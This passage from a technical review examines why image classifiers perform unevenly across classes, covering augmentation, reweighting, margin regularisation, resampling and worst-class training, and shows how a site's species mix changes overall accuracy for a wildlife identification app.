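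An experiment with handwritten digits supports the idea that some images need more training examples than others. Pukowski and Lu (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Hard Samples on Accuracy Reveals In-class Data Imbalance*, classed images as hard if networks misclassified them at a particular point in training. Adding 3,250 easy images to the training set raised accuracy on easy test images from 47% to 80%, while adding 5,000 hard images raised accuracy on hard test images only from 17% to 24%. The experiment changes the number of images, not their spread, and compares images within classes rather than whole classes. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) tests the effect of spread more directly, using a training loss that pulls the features of each class closer together. The loss helped the hardest classes most, but it also changes the final layer's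 margins, so the gain isn't due to reduced spread alone.

### Wrong predictions concentrate on hard classes

When a classifier makes an error, it adds a wrong prediction to some other class. Cui and colleagues measured where these go with a quantity they call Model Prediction Bias. For class k, it is the total probability that the classifier gives to k on photos of all other classes. Write G_n for this total, and G_p for the total probability that it gives to k on photos that do belong to k. If N_k is the number of training photos of class k, then once training has converged,

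G_n + G_p = N_k.

The equation follows from the training loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class. On one photo, the slope of this loss with respect to the logit of class k is p_k − 1 if the photo belongs to k, and p_k if it does not. When training has converged, these slopes add up to zero over all the photos, so the total probability given to class k equals the number of photos in k.

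Suppose a classifier is trained on 1,000 photos per class, and the probabilities it assigns to each class sum to 1,000 over the training set. If it assigns "screen" a total probability of 400 on photos of other classes, the remaining 600 falls on the screen photos, an average of 0.60 each. If it assigns "ostrich" only 20 on photos of other classes, the average on ostrich photos is 0.98. With balanced classes, the more probability a class receives on other classes' photos, the less it receives on its own.

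With unequal training data, the relationship can reverse. A common class with 1,000 photos may receive 100 from other classes and still average 0.90 on its own, while a rare class with 20 photos that receives 10 averages only 0.50. Cui and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained on a version of ImageNet with very unequal class sizes was biased towards the common classes, which were also the most accurate. On the balanced ImageNet, the bias was towards the hard classes. It was weak for photos from the easy third of classes and strongest for those from the hard third, so the hard classes are mostly confused with one another. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example from CIFAR-10, where the two least accurate classes, cats and dogs, look alike.

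Cui and colleagues argue that wrong predictions cause the low accuracy by overwhelming what the network learns from correct examples. The equation alone can't establish this. If the network assigns part of the probability for photos of screens to "monitor", for any reason, it must assign the missing "screen" probability to other photos. The bias then results from the confusion, which overlapping labels or spread-out features could cause.

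### The encoder or the final layer

The same study also tested which part of the network is responsible. In a network trained on unequal class sizes, the final layer has larger weights for common classes, which raises their logits. Retraining only this layer on balanced data evens out the weights and improves accuracy on rare classes. On the balanced ImageNet, the weights were already similar in size for all classes. The study also checked whether hard classes are harder to tell apart because their weights point in nearly the same directions as those of other classes. For most hard classes, the weights were further from those of other classes than was the case for easy classes.

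Cui and colleagues then removed the influence of the learned final layer in two ways. First, they replaced it with a vote among the 20 training photos whose features were most similar to those of the test photo. Second, they trained the networks with a fixed final layer, in which the weight vectors of all classes have the same length and every pair is separated by the same angle. Large accuracy gaps between classes remained in both tests, and they conclude that the problem lies in the features that the encoder produces.

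These tests are interventions, so they are strong evidence that an uneven final layer is not the main cause on balanced data, but they do not show why the features are poor. A photo of a monitor will be close to photos of screens in any good feature space, and the vote among its neighbours uses the same overlapping labels.

### Unequal exposure in web-trained models

A classifier's training data can also be unbalanced even when its developers use the same number of photos for each class. Many classifiers start from an encoder pretrained on a huge collection of web images, and nobody chose how often each species or object appears there. If the wildlife app's developers fine-tuned such an encoder on equal numbers of photos of each species, the pretraining data might still have included far more raccoons than cockatoos.

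In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) estimated how often 4,029 concepts appear in web datasets used to train CLIP-style models. They counted an image-caption pair only if both the image and the caption matched the concept, since captions often don't describe the image. More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the datasets. On average, zero-shot accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of a concept's frequency. For example, if going from 1,000 to 10,000 images of a concept added 8 points, adding another 8 would take a total of 100,000 images.

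*The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that CLIP reaches up to 80% average accuracy on ImageNet but less than 10% on some classes, such as the night snake.

Rare concepts may also be harder for other reasons. A night snake resembles many other snakes and would probably be a difficult class even with plenty of photos. To check their result, Udandarao and colleagues first removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, in case common concepts did well only because the training data contained near-copies of the test images. Accuracy dropped, but its relationship with concept frequency remained. The relationship also remained in models trained on 30 million synthetic image-caption pairs with a different mix of concepts. The second check is more informative because a concept's frequency in the synthetic data need not match its frequency on the web.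 It would still mislead if the rare concepts in the synthetic data were also the harder ones.

The researchers also built a test set with the same number of photos for each of 290 of the rarest concepts. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. The gap reflects both rarity and difficulty, since the set includes animals such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, which look much like their relatives.

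For ordinary supervised training, researchers have direct evidence that exposure matters because they can change the number of photos per class and compare the results, as the plant photo study mentioned earlier did when it evened out the counts. For web-trained models, the evidence here is a strong correlation that held up in two checks.

### How much difficulty depends on the model

If the photos and labels alone made some classes hard, the same classes would be hard for every model. Benz and colleagues found that this is largely the case. They compared the pattern of class accuracies between pairs of architectures using cosine similarity, which appears to work here like a correlation, with 1 meaning the same pattern. The similarity was above 0.88 for every pair on ImageNet and above 0.93 on CIFAR-10. Changing the optimiser or the learning rate schedule made even less difference than changing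 the architecture. They conclude that the differences between classes come from the dataset, not the architecture.

Kaushik and colleagues report a result that is compatible with this one, though it seems to conflict. When they compared pairs of their 11 encoders, an average of 31% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes moved by more than 100 places in the accuracy ranking. Even if class accuracies followed bell curves with a correlation of 0.9 between two models, about 40% of the classes would move that far. Many classes in the middle of the ranking have similar accuracies, so a change of a few points can move one past a hundred others. The app's developers could use another model's weak classes, but not its exact ranking, as a first guess for their own model.

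Models that differ more also agree less about which classes are hard to tell apart. Bell and Sagun (2023), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, tested how well models could distinguish pairs of CIFAR-100's broad classes, such as flowers and aquatic mammals. The models ranged from a simple pre-neural method to an encoder pretrained on a billion Instagram images. Their rankings of the pairs by difficulty were all positively correlated, but some only weakly. Bell and Sagun also tried to predict difficulty from the data alone, but the distance between the average images of two classes explained only about 6% of the variation. The average image is a crude summary, so a better measure might have explained more.

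A network's accuracy on one group of photos can depend on what else it learns. Bell and Sagun took an easy task, telling flowers from aquatic mammals, and a hard one, telling medium-sized mammals from carnivores. They trained ResNet-18 on each task separately, and then on both together with equal numbers of photos. The accuracy gap between the tasks was wider after joint training, though the photos and labels were the same.

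## How training choices widen or narrow the gap between classes

Ordinary training choices can also change how much accuracy differs between classes. Researchers have most closely studied data augmentation, which randomly alters the training photos to give the network more variety.

A common augmentation is the random resized crop. Each time a photo comes up in training, the program cuts out a rectangle at a random position and scales it up to the network's input size. The rectangle's share of the photo's area is equally likely to be anywhere from a lower bound, usually 8%, to 100%. The sides of an 8% crop are about 28% as long as the photo's. If a raccoon stands in one corner, many crops show only grass but are still labeled as raccoons.

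Randomly shifting the colours of training images can also remove what identifies a class. A red fox may come out grey and resemble a coyote, while a moose is still easy to recognise by its outline.

### Classes that lose accuracy

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, measured how cropping training images affects accuracy on each ImageNet class. They varied the minimum crop area from 100% of the image (no cropping) down to 8%, and averaged results over 20 ResNet-50 networks per setting. Stronger crops raised average accuracy, but accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on barn spiders and from 62% to 40% on academic gowns.

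Six pretrained ImageNet networks, tested on cropped photos, needed on average about 30% of a photo to recognise its class. Some classes were still recognisable from 8%, while others became harder to recognise once less than about half was left. With the usual minimum crop size of 8%, 46% of training crops keep less than half of the photo, so classes with the same number of training photos end up with different numbers of usable ones. Colour changes and masked-out patches also affected classes unevenly.

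The damage can carry over to new tasks. Balestriero and colleagues froze networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained a new final layer on 10,000 classes from iNaturalist. Accuracy on one class was 70% when the network was pretrained without random crops and 30% when it was pretrained with them. This is an extreme case among 10,000 classes, so luck probably accounts for part of the drop.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, uses no information about the photos, yet it also affected classes unequally. It limits how complex a function the network can learn, and the best limit differs between classes. The hypothesis that a training choice had raised accuracy was tested separately for each class. With a ResNet-50, it was rejected at the 99% confidence level for 2.6% of classes with crops and 15.3% with weight decay. If neither choice made any difference, the test would reject it for about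 1% of classes by chance. For a small ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, the figures were 0% and 63.9%, so the effect depends heavily on the architecture.

The crops used on one class can affect accuracy on others. When Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping photos from the classes that cropping harmed, those classes still lost accuracy as the crops on all other classes got stronger. Without this effect, choosing the best crop strength separately for each class would raise average accuracy from 77.1% to 79.4%.

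### Why uncropped classes still suffer

*Understanding the detrimental class-level effects of data augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2023) explains why augmentation can lower accuracy on some classes. A strong crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car", so the network learns to classify photos of wheels as cars. Leaving the wheel photos uncropped doesn't help, because the misleading examples come from the car class.

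One study trained ResNet-50 at ten crop strengths, with ten networks for each. Lowering the minimum crop area from 60% to 8% of the image raised average accuracy from 74.7% to 76.8%, but accuracy on the 50 classes that strong crops harmed most fell from 59.1% to 53.9%.

Much of this loss comes from ImageNet's labels. Under the ReaL labels, which accept any valid answer, the same 50 classes lost about 1 point of accuracy instead of 5, and accuracy on barn spiders was highest with the strongest crops. For some pairs of classes, crop strength mainly changes which of two valid names the network predicts. For example, 87% of the photos that fit "sunglass" also fit "sunglasses". Still, 37 classes lost more than 4 points under the ReaL labels, compared with 83 under the original ones.

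Kirichenko and colleagues also examined which classes the network confused with the harmed ones. About 53% of the confusions were between similar things, such as frying pans and woks, and 21% were between things that often appear together, such as academic gowns and mortarboards. Another 16% were between near-synonyms, and 10% were between unrelated things, such as bath towels and pillows. They left out animals because ImageNet's animal labels are less reliable, so the shares may differ for the wildlife app.

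They weakened the crops for the 50 classes whose labels the network had begun to assign wrongly more often, such as "car" in the example. This raised accuracy on the harmed classes from 53.9% to 56.3%, recovering a little under half of the loss, and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.1 points. Leaving the harmed classes uncropped instead, as in the earlier attempt, lowered their accuracy to 43.0%. The researchers chose the classes and crop strengths using the same validation photos they used to measure accuracy, so the gain on new photos may be smaller.

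### Why augmentation can still help hard classes

Cui and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They trained ViT-B on ImageNet with and without three augmentations. AutoAugment applies an automatically chosen set of changes, such as rotations. Mixup blends two photos, CutMix pastes part of one photo into another, and both methods blend the labels in proportion. The three augmentations together raised accuracy from 64.2% to 68.9% on the hard third of classes and from 94.0% to 95.4% on the easy third.

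Both results can be true because a third of ImageNet is about 333 classes, so their average accuracy can rise while accuracy on some of them, such as barn spiders, falls. Suppose that all 50 classes harmed in the crop experiment belong to the hard third. Their loss of 5.2 points each would lower that third's average by 0.8 points. The other 950 classes gained 2.5 points on average. If the remaining 283 hard classes gained that much, the hard third's average would still rise by about 1.3 points.

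CutMix and cropping also label images differently. If a quarter of a CutMix image comes from a photo labeled "wheel", its label is one-quarter "wheel", whereas a crop keeps its full original label. This can't be the whole explanation, because Kirichenko and colleagues found that mixup, which mixes labels too, also increased confusion between related classes on CIFAR-100.

The three augmentations reduced error by more percentage points on the hard classes, but by a smaller proportion. The error rate fell by 13% on the hard third of classes (from 35.8% to 31.1%) and by 23% on the easy third (from 6.0% to 4.6%).

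On CIFAR-100, Cui and colleagues found that AutoAugment raised accuracy on the hardest third of classes by 2.6 points and lowered it on the easiest third by 0.5. These figures probably overstate how much AutoAugment narrows the gap, because the classes were ranked using the network trained without it, and ranking classes by a network's own results widens that network's gap. The ImageNet comparison avoids this problem because it used a ResNet-50 to rank the classes for both versions of ViT-B.

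Pretraining had a similar effect to augmentation. Pretraining ViT-B to fill in hidden patches of photos, without using labels, raised its accuracy from 64.8% to 68.9% on the hard third and from 94.3% to 95.4% on the easy third. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to give altered copies of a photo similar features, raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the hard third by at most 0.6 points.

Hesse and colleagues compared training methods using their class balance score, which combines accuracy and confidence and is higher when classes are more equal. Pretraining without labels followed by full fine-tuning raised the average score from 0.79 to 0.81. Three other recipes lowered it from 0.78 to about 0.75, with almost no change in accuracy. All three combine augmentation with a different loss, and two also use long training. Adversarial training, which uses photos altered to fool the network,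 lowered class balance from 0.80 to 0.78 and accuracy from 82% to 74%.

### Reweighting classes

The standard remedy for unequal training data is to weight each class in the training loss in inverse proportion to its number of photos. If every class has 1,000 photos, all the weights are equal. Multiplying the whole loss by a constant doesn't change which network minimises it, so this remedy has no effect on balanced data.

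Another method, logit adjustment, adds ln(share of j / share of k) to the logit of each wrong class j when training on a photo of class k. When the shares are equal, this term is ln 1 = 0. After deployment, developers can also use the same logarithms to correct predictions for a site's uneven class mix.

Cui and colleagues instead based the weights on class difficulty, measured by the average probability the network gave the true class on validation photos. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this raised accuracy on the hard third of classes by 2.0 points but lowered it by 1.3 on the medium third and 1.4 on the easy third. Overall accuracy fell by 0.2 points. Part of the apparent shift towards the hard classes may again come from the ranking of classes, which seems to be based on the baseline ResNet-50's results.

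### Larger margins for some classes

*Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* proposes a method called MR², which changes the loss so that some classes need a larger lead over their rivals. For a photo of class k with logits z, the loss is

loss = ln(1 + Σ_{j≠k} e^((z_j − z_k)/γ_k)).

If the margin γ_k is 1 for every class, this is the ordinary training loss. MR² sets it to

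γ_k = c · m_k^(1/3) / (average of m_j^(1/3) over all classes), where m_k = ‖μ_k‖² + ‖s_k‖².

Here μ_k is the centre of the class's features, ‖s_k‖² is their average squared distance from that centre, and c is the average margin, which the researchers tuned.

Suppose m is 1 for kangaroos and 8 for raccoons, and c = 1. The cube roots are 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so the margins are 0.67 and 1.33. If the correct logit is 2 higher than the only other logit, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−3)) ≈ 0.05 for a kangaroo and ln(1 + e^(−1.5)) ≈ 0.20 for a raccoon. A raccoon photo needs twice the lead to reach the same loss, so training keeps pushing the raccoon logits further apart.

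The cube root comes from an upper bound on the error on new photos:

error ≤ (training loss)/ln 2 + C · √(Σ_k m_k/γ_k²) + a small term,

where C depends on the numbers of classes and photos and on the size of the final layer's weights. Larger margins shrink the sum but raise the training loss, so the researchers fix the average margin and ask how best to divide it between the classes. At the optimum, a small extra margin must reduce the sum equally for every class. The reduction is proportional to m_k/γ_k³, so γ_k must be proportional to the cube root of m_k. In the example, equal margins give a sum of 1 + 8 = 9, and the margins above give 6.75.

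The bound is useful for deciding how to divide the margins, but it doesn't predict the error rate. On ImageNet it would be far above 100% for any realistic weights.

The margin m_k is also only weakly linked to feature spread. On ImageNet, ‖s_k‖ is on average about a third of ‖μ_k‖, so m_k depends mostly on how far the centre is from zero. A class with twice the usual spread would get a margin only about 9% larger than a class with the usual spread and an equally distant centre. In CLIP models, every feature vector has length 1, which makes m_k the same for all classes, so the researchers replace the ordinary length with one that adds up cubes instead of squares. This measures how unevenly a vector's length is divided among its coordinates, not the spread of a class.

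To limit spread directly, MR² also penalises pairs of same-class photos whose squared distance in feature space exceeds twice the average class spread. On CIFAR-100 with a small ResNet, the class-specific margins alone raised accuracy on the hard third by 3.7 points, the distance penalty alone raised it by 2.1, and the two together raised it by 5.2. A single margin for all classes lowered it by 0.2 points, so the differences between the margins matter, whatever they measure.

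In the main ImageNet test, which used a fine-tuned CLIP ResNet-50, MR² raised accuracy from 56.4% to 59.6% on the hard third of classes, from 91.1% to 91.5% on the easy third, and from 75.2% to 76.9% overall. The 14 baselines were ordinary training and 13 other methods. None of the 13 raised accuracy on the hard third by more than 0.9 points, and two that set margins by class frequency lowered it slightly. This is evidence that MR²'s gain isn't an artefact of how the classes were ranked, because such an artefact would have helped the other retrained networks too. However, the researchers ran all the baselines themselves and may have tuned their own method more carefully.

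### More training photos for hard classes

Pukowski and Osmani made balanced datasets unbalanced on purpose. Their hardness-based resampling estimates each class's difficulty from the average margins of ten trained networks and sets a target number of photos in proportion to it. A dial, α, controls how far to move towards the target:

new number = old number + α × (target − old number).

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training photos per class. A class with 12% of the total difficulty has a target of 6,000 photos (12% of 50,000). It gets 6,000 at α = 1 and 8,000 at α = 3. Easy classes lose their easiest photos.

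Adding copies of existing photos, or blends of photos from the same class, made little difference because neither adds new information. The best results on the full datasets came from adding the hardest images made by a diffusion model, a type of image generator. This reduced the accuracy gap between easy and hard classes from 4.3 to 2.9 points on CIFAR-10 and from 16.5 to 13.8 on CIFAR-100. These appear to be the results at the strongest settings, since the paper also reports reductions of only about 0.5 and 1 point.

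Real photos worked better on CIFAR-100. Pukowski and Osmani set aside between a third and three-quarters of the training photos at random and drew the extra photos from that set. This narrowed the gap by about 4 points on CIFAR-100 and 1 point on CIFAR-10. For the wildlife app, this suggests collecting more photos of species that the classifier often gets wrong, even if those species already have as many photos as the others.

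Overall accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly, although α = 3 lowered it markedly on CIFAR-100. The main drawback was in precision, the share of photos given a label that really belong to that class. With more raccoons in training, the classifier labels more photos "raccoon", so it finds more of the real raccoons but also mislabels more of the other animals. Hard classes already had low precision, so resampling widened the precision gap as it narrowed the accuracy gap. The experiments used only ResNet-18 on small images, so it is unclear how well the method works at the scale of ImageNet.

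### Training for the worst class

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all photos. Worst-class optimisation minimises the loss of whichever class currently has the highest one:

minimise over the network's weights: max_k (average loss on class k).

A common version, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), gives more weight during training to the classes with the highest loss. If the features stay fixed, this can lower average accuracy, as evening out the errors did in the earlier example with two bell-curve classes.

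In the CLIP ResNet-50 comparison, DRO raised accuracy by 0.8 points on the hard third of classes and 1.0 on the medium third, but lowered it by 0.1 on the easy third. FairDRO, a variant, raised it by 0.9 points on the hard third and 0.4 on the easy third. On CIFAR-100, FairDRO widened the gap slightly, raising accuracy by 1.2 points on the easy third and 1.0 on the hard third. These effects are probably small partly because the method acts on the training loss. A large network can fit even the hard classes' training photos closely, and much of the gap appears only on new photos.

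Two related methods, LfF and JTT, put more weight on individual photos that another network gets wrong. Cui and colleagues found that both reduced accuracy on all three thirds of CIFAR-100, and that LfF reduced it by 2.4 points on the hard third. Networks tend to get mislabelled photos wrong, so these methods may emphasise labelling errors.

### How much of the gap remains

The table shows the accuracy gap between easy and hard classes before and after each change in training. The studies group classes differently, so gaps can be compared only within a row.

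| Change in training | Data and network | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) | Overall accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment, mixup and CutMix | ImageNet, ViT-B | 29.8 | 26.5 | +2.8 |
| Pretraining on hidden patches | ImageNet, ViT-B | 29.5 | 26.5 | +2.5 |
| Reweighting by difficulty | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 33.7 | 30.3 | −0.2 |
| DRO | ImageNet, CLIP ResNet-50 | 34.7 | 33.8 | +0.7 |
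| MR² | ImageNet, CLIP ResNet-50 | 34.7 | 31.9 | +1.7 |
| Hardness-based resampling | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 16.5 | 13.8 | about 0 |

MR², the best method in the CLIP comparison, narrowed the gap by only 8%. The network still mislabelled 40% of the photos in the hard third, compared with 8.5% in the easy third. Adding AutoAugment to MR² narrowed the gap only slightly more, to 31.2 points. Hardness-based resampling narrowed the gap by 16% on CIFAR-100 and by about a third on CIFAR-10.

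Better training can't close all of the remaining gap on ImageNet, because these accuracies are measured against the original labels, which give each image only one label, so some valid answers count as wrong.

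## How the class mix at a site changes overall accuracy

How much the remaining accuracy gap between classes affects the wildlife app's users depends on what they photograph. A weighted average of the per-class accuracies gives the size of the effect.

### Site accuracy as a weighted average

With π_k as the share of class k at a site and a_k as its accuracy, the site accuracy A is

A = Σ π_k a_k = π_1 a_1 + π_2 a_2 + … + π_K a_K.

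In the two-class example, accuracy is 90% on the easy species and 60% on the hard one. At a site where 20% of photos show the easy species and 80% show the hard one, overall accuracy is A = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 66%. At a site with the shares swapped, it is 84%. Overall accuracy differs by 18 points between the two sites, although the classifier is the same and the photos are equally clear.

To see whether a given skew helps or hurts, we can split each share into the even share, 1/K, and the remainder, π_k − 1/K. The even shares contribute the balanced accuracy, written ā. The remainders add up to zero over all classes, so subtracting ā from every a_k doesn't change what they contribute:

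A = ā + Σ (π_k − 1/K)(a_k − ā).

The average of these K products is the covariance between share and accuracy, so

A = ā + K × covariance(share, accuracy).

The covariance is positive if the more common classes tend to have higher accuracy, and negative if they tend to have lower accuracy. At the 20/80 site, the easy class's share is 0.3 below an even share and its accuracy is 0.15 above the average. The hard class's share is 0.3 above an even share and its accuracy is 0.15 below the average. Multiplying the two differences gives −0.045 for each class, so the covariance, which is the mean of these products, is also −0.045, and A = 0.75 − 2 × 0.045 = 0.66.

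Skew therefore has no direction of its own. If every class had the same accuracy, even an extreme mix would leave site accuracy unchanged.

Cui and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and found accuracies of 93.1%, 81.1% and 59.4% on the easy, medium and hard thirds of classes. If 60% of a site's photos came from the easy third, 30% from the medium third and 10% from the hard third, with equally common classes within each third, accuracy at that site would be 86.1%. With the easy and hard shares swapped, it would be 69.3%. The developers' balanced test gives 77.8%, which is more than 8 points too low for the first site and more than 8 points too high for the second.

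### What has to stay the same

The formula always holds if π_k and a_k describe the same photos. But developers who want to predict accuracy at a new site have to take the a_k from their own test photos. The prediction is correct only if the classifier is frozen and the site differs from the test set by pure label shift, which leaves every a_k unchanged.

A classifier with fixed weights can still label the same photo differently in two places. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes how SpeciesNet, a camera-trap classifier with more than 2,000 labels, filters its predictions by the camera's country. In Canada, such a filter could prevent the model from mistaking a raccoon for a raccoon dog, an East Asian animal with a similar face mask, but it could not do so in Japan, where both animals live. The developers would therefore need to measure per-class accuracy a_k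 separately in each country.

The images of a class can also change from site to site. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* reviews earlier work in which accuracy fell substantially at camera locations absent from the training data. For example, in *SatoyamaCT* (2026), a benchmark of night-time infrared photos from Japan, classifiers tested in a new region labelled photos of wild boar, Japanese hares and raccoon dogs as sika deer, the dominant class, with probabilities of about 97% to 99%. These errors would barely lower accuracy at a site where almost all the animals are deer. A site with many boar would lose accuracy both because its mix is different and because a_k for boar is lower there than in the test.

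Jeon and colleagues found large differences between cameras even on their balanced test sets, which remove the effect of unequal class shares. They tested BioCLIP 2, which can recognise more than 800,000 species, without training it on any camera's images. For each camera, they gave it a list of the species found there. Balanced accuracy was above 90% at 161 of the 546 cameras and between 50% and 80% at another 162. The differences must come from which species live at each site and what the images look like there.

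Accuracy is zero on species missing from the classifier's list, so if they make up 10% of a site's photos, site accuracy can't exceed 90%.

Even when the assumptions hold, a prediction for a skewed site is less precise than the balanced accuracy from the same test. Each a_k contains sampling error, and a skewed mix puts most of the weight on a few of them. The standard error of the predicted site accuracy is

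√(Σ π_k² a_k(1 − a_k)/n),

where n is the number of test photos per class. For an app with 201 species and 50 test photos of each, the standard error of the balanced accuracy is about 0.4 points if the class accuracies resemble those of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. For a site with a Zipf mix at α = 1, it is about 1.2 points. Developers who know which species are common at a site can reduce the error by testing on more photos of those species.

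### The Nazar experiment

Hao and colleagues studied class skew by simulating a species app. They took 201 animal classes from ImageNet, leaving out pets, and trained three ResNets from scratch on an average of 793 photos per class. They kept 50 photos per class for validation and used another 500 per class to represent photos taken by the app's users. On clean validation photos, balanced accuracy was 72.1% for ResNet-18, 75.4% for ResNet-34 and 76.1% for ResNet-50.

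The emulation covered 1 January to 21 April 2020. It had seven locations, of which the paper names six: New York, Tibet, Beijing, New South Wales, the United Kingdom and Quebec. By default, each location had 16 devices, each taking an average of two photos a day. That makes about 3,600 photos per location over the 112 days.

The Zipf parameter α was 0 in the default setting and 1 in the high-skew setting, and each location's shares were assigned to species at random. At α = 1, the most common of 201 species makes up 17% of a location's photos.

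In a 2023 preprint, Hao and colleagues report that overall accuracy fell under high skew, while the drift detector flagged more photos. They plot the fall but don't give its size in the text. Their explanation is that accuracy may suffer at a location with a higher proportion of photos from low-accuracy classes, which follows from the formula for site accuracy. But the class shares in their experiment were random, so easy classes were as likely to become common as hard ones, and there was no reason to expect a fall.

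### Random shares change the spread, not the average

Suppose the K class shares are shuffled at random among the classes. Each class is equally likely to get any of the shares, so its expected share is 1/K. The expected site accuracy therefore equals the balanced accuracy, however skewed the shares are.

What changes is how far a single site can be from this average. Let v be the variance of the shares on the cards:

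v = (Σ π_k² − 1/K)/K.

When shares are repeatedly dealt to the K classes, each class's share has variance v. The shares always add up to 1, so a larger share for one class leaves less for the others. Because the total has zero variance, the shares of any two classes have covariance −v/(K − 1).

Site accuracy is the sum of each class's share times its accuracy. Adding up the variances and covariances, with d_k = a_k − ā, gives

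variance of A = v Σ d_k² − (v/(K − 1)) Σ_{j≠k} d_j d_k.

Because the d_k add up to zero, the last sum equals −Σ d_k². If V is the variance of the class accuracies, dividing by K, then Σ d_k² = KV, and the result is

variance of A = (Σ π_k² − 1/K) × K/(K − 1) × V.

The two-class example confirms the formula. With shares of 0.2 and 0.8, Σ π_k² is 0.68, and V is 0.15² = 0.0225. The variance is 0.18 × 2 × 0.0225 = 0.0081, so the standard deviation is 9 points. This is correct because the only possible accuracies are 66% and 84%, each 9 points from 75%.

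The class mix affects the result only through Σ π_k², the probability that two randomly chosen photos from the site show the same class. The inverse of this probability is an effective number of classes. For 201 classes at α = 1, Σ π_k² is 0.047 and its inverse is about 21, so the site's accuracy varies almost as much as if it had 21 equally common classes drawn at random.

For this mix, the standard deviation of site accuracy is 0.206 times that of the class accuracies. Hao and colleagues plot the class accuracies and call them highly variable. If the class accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points, close to the estimate of 14.5 for ResNet-50 on all of ImageNet, site accuracy has a standard deviation of 3.1 points. With independent draws at seven sites, the average over the sites has a standard deviation of 3.1/√7 ≈ 1.2 points. The table gives the same calculation for other values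 of α.

| α | Share of the commonest class | Effective number of classes | Standard deviation, one site (points) | Standard deviation, average of seven sites (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 201 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.7% | 123 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 17.0% | 21 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 40.5% | 5.1 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 61.0% | 2.5 | 9.5 | 3.6 |

### How large a fall chance can explain

At α = 1, the seven-site average would fall by at least 1 point in about one experiment out of five, and by at least 2 points in about one out of 23. Rises of these sizes would be equally common. A 5-point fall would be more than four standard deviations from zero, so chance would be a poor explanation unless the class accuracies varied far more than assumed here. Such a fall would also be more plausible if all seven locations had the same random ranking, because the standard deviation would be 3.1 points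 instead of 1.2. However, the paper describes different distributions for the locations.

The bell curve behind these probabilities is only an approximation, because some classes are far below the average accuracy and none can be far above it. On ImageNet, ResNet-50's accuracy is 16% on its worst class and 100% on its best, with an average of about 78%. If 17% of a site's photos show the worst class, that class alone lowers the site's overall accuracy by about 10.5 points, whereas the same share of the best class raises it by only 3.7 points. Large falls are therefore more common than large rises, and small rises are more common than small falls.

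Running the same seven sites with another network would be a weak check on the result. Benz and colleagues showed that networks tend to have low accuracy on the same classes, so a site whose random class mix lowered ResNet-50's accuracy would probably lower ResNet-18's too. New random mixes would be a better check and require no new predictions, because anyone with the 201 class accuracies can insert thousands of mixes into the formula.

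The experiment still illustrates what can happen to a particular group of sites. If ResNet-50's balanced accuracy is 76%, about one site in twenty would have overall accuracy below 70% or above 82% at α = 1, even though no individual photo would look unusual.

### When the common classes are the hard ones

Skew lowers accuracy systematically when something makes hard classes more common than easy ones at the places where people use the classifier. The covariance formula shows how strong this link has to be. If ρ is the correlation between share and accuracy over the K classes, then

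A − ā = ρ × √(K Σ π_k² − 1) × (standard deviation of the a_k).

For 201 classes at α = 1, the square root is 2.92. If class accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points, site accuracy changes by about 44 points times ρ. A correlation of −0.1 between class share and class accuracy would be hard to see in a scatter plot, but it lowers site accuracy by 4.4 points. Unlike the effect of random shares, this loss doesn't average out over many sites.

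Training data are one source of such a correlation. *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026) studied classifiers trained on African wildlife photos in which some species were much more common than others. One training set had only 2% as many warthogs as impalas. Training on unbalanced data generally raised accuracy on the more common species and lowered it on the rare ones, usually by around 5 to 10 points, although five classes showed no consistent pattern.

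Whether unbalanced training raises overall accuracy depends on the mix of species at the site. Suppose it adds 5 points on species that were common in training and removes 5 on rare ones. A site where 80% of photos show the common species gains 3 points (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5), while a site where only 20% do loses 3. The developers may not notice the loss if their test photos come from the same cameras as their training photos.

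Training sets can be very uneven. *Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes* (2026) describes 3.7 million North American camera-trap images, more than half of which show domestic cows. A model trained on all of them might do very well on a ranch and badly in a forest. The researchers capped each of the 48 classes at 100,000 images, partly to reduce overfitting, which left 816,495 images.

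Lookalike classes at the same site can have a similar effect. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Palleon*, a system for processing video on mobile devices, point out that two mixes with the same number of classes can differ in difficulty. For example, telling houses from dogs is easier than telling huskies from Alaskan malamutes. Their system adapts its model to the classes currently in view, so it benefits when those classes are easy to tell apart. A frozen classifier chooses between all its classes, so its accuracy on huskies doesn't depend on whether malamutes are nearby. But it probably confuses the two breeds, which gives both a low a_k, so its accuracy will be low at a site with many of both.

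App users may also submit disproportionately many photos of species that are hard to identify, since someone who can recognise a moose has little reason to ask an app about it. If the classifier is also less accurate on those species, its accuracy at almost every site will be below its balanced accuracy. An emulation with random class shares cannot detect this effect, because it removes any link between how common a species is and how hard it is to classify.

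### How skewed real sites are

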